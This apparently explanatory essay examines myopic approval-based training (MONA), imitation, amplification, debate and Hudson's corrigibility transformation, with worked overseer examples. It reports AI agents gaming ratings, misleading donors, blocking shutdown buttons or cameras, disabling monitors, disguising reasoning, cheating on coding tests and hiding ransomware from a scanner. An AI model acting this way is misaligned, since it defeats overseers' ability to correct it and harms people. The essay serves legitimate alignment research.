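Ratings can carry only as much foresight as the overseer has, unless the overseer bases them on the results of the agent's actions. Rating actions by their results can make an agent more capable, but it also gives the agent more to gain by shaping what the overseer sees.

Christiano accepted that an act-based agent sees no further ahead than its user. He thought this was workable because people only need to be "within striking distance" of their machines. It seemed fine to him if a person took a few days to evaluate a decision that a machine made in seconds, and the person could also delegate the evaluation to others they trusted. He thought the arrangement had to work only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, by which time new ideas would have replaced current thinking about AI.

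Ngo thought the limit was a serious disadvantage. To rate an action before seeing its effects, an overseer has to predict every mechanism the agent should learn to use. Ngo concluded that the overseer would have to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more intelligent. In ordinary training, the overseer only has to recognise a good result, and the agent works out which of its actions produced it.

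The earlier case of an email to a possible donor is based on one of his examples. In ordinary training, Hugh can give the email a reward of 0 and wait for the donor's response instead of guessing it. If the reply arrives one step later and Hugh gives it a reward of 10, training with γ = 0.9 credits the email with 9.

Ngo agreed that nobody can wait decades to score a plan, so long plans require some forecasting under either method. Shah used the same fact to defend ratings, arguing that somebody has to predict the distant effects, and people can't yet trust the agent to predict them and then choose what people would consider good. The handicap is therefore clearest for actions whose results appear within minutes or months, soon enough to help with training.

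### Move 37

The best-known example of foresight that people lacked comes from the board game Go. Top players thought the program AlphaGo had blundered on move 37 of its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, and they recognized the move as brilliant only after the game. AlphaGo's designers could train it with a simple reward for winning. Ngo estimated that developing it would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move.

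Farquhar and colleagues accept that their MONA method would make a move like Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn. But they point out that the move was good because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a score might be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or a way to exploit the score, and they don't think people can always tell which. An overseer who refuses to reward strategies he can't understand avoids those exploits but also misses the discoveries.

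An agent trained on an overseer's ratings can still do things the overseer would not have done. In a post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah suggest that an agent could work faster and at a larger scale than people can, or invent a strategy and explain why it would work. A program might therefore earn a high rating for a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 if it could explain the move convincingly in advance.

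### What the overseer doesn't know about the project

Byrnes expects the loss to be much more than a few brilliant moves. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he examines a version of the idea in which an AI thinks in isolation and then proposes a step. The overseer sometimes checks the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training reinforces only the thinking done since the previous step.

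He agrees that this solves the narrow problem it targets. Without it, an AI might gain a little power unnoticed, score better as a result, and become bolder each time training rewarded this. But he thinks it might also prevent highly capable systems from doing anything significant.

The overseer may find it hard to rate the agent's proposals because the agent knows more about its project than he does. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier how hot its factory gets when tempering steel bolts. This may be the right question, but the overseer has to distinguish it from many similar questions that would lead nowhere. The agent won't help him do this, because it is only trying to propose whatever will look best to him. Byrnes thinks the overseer might have to redo much of the project to judge a single step.

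Information gathering is especially hard to rate. In another of his examples, an AI says it is unsure about laser safety rules and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The purchase is worthwhile only if the AI really is unsure. The overseer can check whether he himself would be unsure, but the AI may have learned the answer earlier in the project. The ratings then favour requests that sound useful over requests that would resolve the AI's doubts.

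Byrnes also thinks the method doesn't solve the problem of an agent's own goals. To predict ratings, an agent has to form expectations about the future, and these will tend to match what the overseer hopes for. The agent may come to want certain futures for their own sake. As long as these desires help it earn high ratings, training strengthens them. They might not make the agent misbehave until it faces an unfamiliar situation, when correction could come too late.

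His estimate assumes that future AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, and he warns that it may not apply to large language models. Shah is more optimistic about everyday tasks. In a discussion below the MONA post, he considered an agent that clicks on the menu by mistake while booking a restaurant table, because its overseer wasn't paying attention. The overseer can see what has happened so far and can approve of going back and then clicking the right link. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. This works because the overseer understands restaurant websites, whereas Byrnes's examples concern projects that the overseer may not understand.

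### Six ways to build a rating

Ratings can depend on real results to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways for an overseer to produce ratings, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table below applies each one to the first email in a fundraising campaign that Arthur is running for the library.

| How Hugh rates the email | What Arthur can learn to do | How Arthur could gain unfairly |
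|---|---|---|
| Predicts how he would finish the campaign himself | Start plans that Hugh could complete | Make the email look better than it is |
| Predicts how useful the email will be if Arthur continues | Follow plans that Hugh understands but could not carry out | Make the email look better than it is |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | Follow plans that only the experts understand | Use a trick that the experts foresee but do not report |
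| Finishes the campaign himself, usually in a simulation, and scores the result | Start plans whose value Hugh did not foresee | Lead Hugh to complete a trick without noticing |
| Has Arthur finish the campaign in a simulation and scores the result | Follow plans that Hugh could neither foresee nor carry out | Use any trick that works in the simulation |
| Has Arthur finish the real campaign and scores the result | Follow any plan that works | Use any trick that works |

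Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers should often predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues. People usually find it easier to judge a plan than to devise one and carry it out, so relying on such predictions allows more than asking the overseer how he would finish the task himself.

A prediction market can predict outcomes that the overseer can't foresee, but its traders may foresee a trick and bet that it will succeed without reporting it, as in the earlier example about donations. If the overseer in the loan experiment relied on such a market, traders who noticed hidden clues about nationality in a summary would bet on a high score, and he would approve the summary without learning why they expected one. A research team could cause the same problem if the overseer asked it only to forecast the score.

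Once Hugh finishes the campaign himself and looks at the result, Arthur can exploit his reactions. Suppose Arthur's first email hints that the donor will get to choose the library's books. Hugh might repeat the hint in later emails without realising it is misleading, and the donation would then make the first email look excellent. Arthur can gain from tricks that Hugh completes by accident, though not from those he is very unlikely to complete. The experiment in which a frozen model made the loan decisions produced this kind of failure.

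If Arthur finishes the campaign in a perfect simulation, it has much the same incentives as in ordinary training. In practice, simulations leave things out, which removes some opportunities to cheat. For example, if the simulation has no bank, Arthur can't learn that altering bank records raises its score. Replaying the real campaign and calculating the ratings from its results removes even this protection and makes the method equivalent to ordinary training.

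Even the safe end of this range leaves some room for judgement. Shah said that for an agent operating a computer, he would probably let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this was safe and would prevent many simple errors. Farquhar and colleagues have not yet measured how safety and capability change across all six methods in a realistic setting.

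### Training over several steps

An overseer can also let training count real results for a limited time and use a rating for everything beyond that. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia, where M is the number of future steps that count. Training favours the action with the highest value of:

expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴹrₘ) + rating of the step after that

r₀ is the immediate reward, and rₘ is the reward M steps later. Suppose each step is a day, M is 2, and Arthur emails a donor on Monday. Training counts the rewards from Monday to Wednesday and Hugh's rating of what Arthur does on Thursday. If the donor replies on Wednesday, Hugh does not have to predict the reply. But if Arthur gets a good reply by misleading the donor, training credits Monday's email for that too.

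Unlike a fixed limit, a discount reduces the weight of later rewards without eliminating them. With γ at 0.9, a trick that earns 1,000 points after 30 steps still adds about 42 points to the value of its first step. With a fixed limit of M = 10 steps, the trick adds nothing directly to that value.

Later rewards can still affect Monday's action indirectly. Monday's total depends on what Arthur will do on Wednesday, and training for Wednesday's action counts rewards up to Friday. A reward on Friday can therefore change what Arthur learns to do on Wednesday, and so which action is best on Monday. Farquhar and colleagues find this influence hard to predict but think it is probably less dangerous than training directly on the later rewards. In their camera test, a longer horizon made up for poor ratings until it was long enough for the agent to learn to block the camera.

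Changing the size of a step has a similar effect. If a step is writing one email, Hugh can check it closely, but if it is running the whole campaign, one-step training rewards everything that happens within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step safely smaller than what the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. They acknowledge that this could be a severe restriction for an agent far more capable than people, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

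### Keeping the overseer ahead of the agent

Developers could improve the overseer's forecasts instead of letting ratings depend on results. Shah hoped to do this with AI systems that help the overseer. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by dividing the work among copies of the current AI, and developers train a new AI to give similar answers more quickly. The person can then use copies of the new AI to answer harder questions. In debate, two AIs argue before a judge, and each helps the judge find faults in the other's arguments.

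The overseer in these schemes is a slow team, and the agent is a fast system that learns from it. The agent could be more capable than any one person but less capable than the whole team. Shah added that it could surprise the team with a new idea, as long as the team would have reached it given enough time. He conceded that developers who want an agent more powerful than its overseer shouldn't expect one-step training to make it behave much better in new situations than ordinary training would.

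Ngo also considered iterated amplification important, but he saw no reason for the improved overseer to give ratings when it could use rewards to correct its earlier judgements. His objection is weaker if the agent can influence how the results appear.

Byrnes rejects iterated amplification because he doubts it can produce AI powerful enough to matter to the problem of superintelligence. A reader commenting on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* suggested extending the overseer's knowledge by rewarding an AI for explaining unfamiliar ideas in terms a simulated supervisor can understand. The reader argued that the AI must have built these ideas from simpler ones, some of which the supervisor may know. This could help Hugh understand a new investment, but he would still need a way to tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one.

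In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic helped the judge but often invented errors when the judge was weaker. AI assistance therefore seems to work best when the overseer is fairly capable.

### Imitating the overseer

Hubinger preferred that the overseer write their own answer to each question and never rate the agent's actions. Training would reward the agent for matching the overseer's answer. If Hugh writes a plain letter to a donor, Arthur scores well by writing a similar one. Arthur gains nothing from a letter that would charm Hugh into approval, because Hugh's opinion of Arthur's letter doesn't affect the score.

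The agent can still show foresight under this scheme. Hugh writes his letter with the library's future in mind, so an accurate imitation of it also helps the library in the long run. Hubinger hoped that an agent could perform well on long tasks by staying as close as possible to a very capable overseer, without being told which results to seek.

Demski's point about copying a planner also applies here, because the result depends on what the agent imitates. If the overseer would deceive a donor to keep the library open, a faithful copy would too. Hubinger answered that an agent that copies a planner could still differ internally from one that plans for itself. For example, an agent that wanted the best total score over many questions might give simpler answers to make its later answers easier to match, while an agent trying only to match the current answer would have no reason to do so.

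Imitation also limits what an agent can achieve, because the agent has to give the answer its overseer would give, even if the overseer would recognise other answers as good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that MONA could surpass an imitator. Byrnes thinks an AI trained almost entirely by imitating human writing would probably plan only in ways typical of people, which would rule out a coup against humanity. But he is very sceptical that such training could produce an AI able to transform the world.

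### A goal that accepts updates

Another approach is to let the agent use its own foresight while trying to ensure that people can still correct it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to modify almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts changes sent through an approved channel.

In his example, an agent trying to reach a target has to cross a square where it may receive a request to shut down. It can first make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 8 to the agent by the direct route and 6 with the detour, and shutting down is worth 0. On the direct route, there is a 50% chance of a request.

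If the agent has to obey every request, the direct route is worth only 4 on average, so it presses the button. Hudson's first safety measure is to let the agent refuse requests without penalty. The agent can then go straight to the target and refuse any request, which is worth 8, so the button is no longer useful to it.

He then replaces the original goal with a new reward for each action:

reward = value of the action if the agent refused all updates + a small bonus for accepting them

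The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action, and training ignores all later rewards. With a bonus of 0.1, the four choices compare as follows.

| Action | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Go straight and accept requests | 4 | 8.1 |
| Press the button and refuse requests | 6 | 6 |
| Press the button and accept requests | 6 | 6.1 |

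The agent does best by going straight to the target and accepting any request. It loses nothing by accepting, because the reward always assumes that it refused. It also has no incentive to hide its mistakes to avoid correction, because hiding them takes effort and the reward already leaves out the effect of being corrected. Hudson proved that an agent with the new goal performs as well as one with the original goal until somebody requests an update, under certain conditions, including that the original goal doesn't value the agent keeping that goal for its own sake.

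MONA uses a person's forecast of an action's value, while Hudson's method uses the agent's own forecast. An agent trained with Hudson's method can therefore learn moves that its overseer would never understand, but there is also a risk that it learns tricks the overseer would never notice.

Hudson showed this difference in an experiment with three language models. He gave them coding tasks they could pass only by cheating on the tests, and told them they would be shut down if a monitor caught them planning to cheat. When the models' goal was to pass the tests and they knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When he described the converted goal to them instead, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost zero. But the models still cheated 92% of the time, so they resisted correction far less without becoming more honest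 about the task.

In this experiment, Hudson changed only the models' instructions and did not train them on the new goal. He did train agents in two small gridworlds. In one, the converted goal usually produced the intended response to shutdown requests, while the alternatives almost never did. The other tested whether agents would accept a new goal, and giving them a large reward for each update worked about as well as the converted goal.

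In the library example, if Arthur had such a goal, it could keep trying to preserve the fund until Hugh sent an update telling it to buy the mobile library. It would then accept the change, but it would not follow Hugh's wishes just because it had learned of them. Hudson acknowledges that an agent might do serious damage before anyone sends an update, or block one by accident. Whoever controls the update channel could also redirect the agent to serve private interests.

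### Use in deployed systems

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train the systems of that time with MONA. They thought the risks were still small enough for developers to rely on watching for bad behaviour and correcting it. But they warned against training an agent to avoid its monitor.

Suppose an agent whose task is to make money starts sending emails with ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner detects the malicious code, and the developers use its warnings to lower the agent's score. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval unless the overseer saw some benefit in it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which can leave behind the bacteria that resist it. They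 suggest that MONA might be worth using despite its drawbacks where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

A reader asked why companies had not already adopted the method if it worked, and Shah replied that his job at one of them made it difficult to speculate in public. Neither the MONA paper nor Hudson's describes a deployed model trained with far-sighted ratings, and it is unclear whether any developer had trained one this way by late 2026. If Knox and colleagues are right about how people judge replies, some deployed chatbots may have been trained on something close to far-sighted ratings without their developers planning it.
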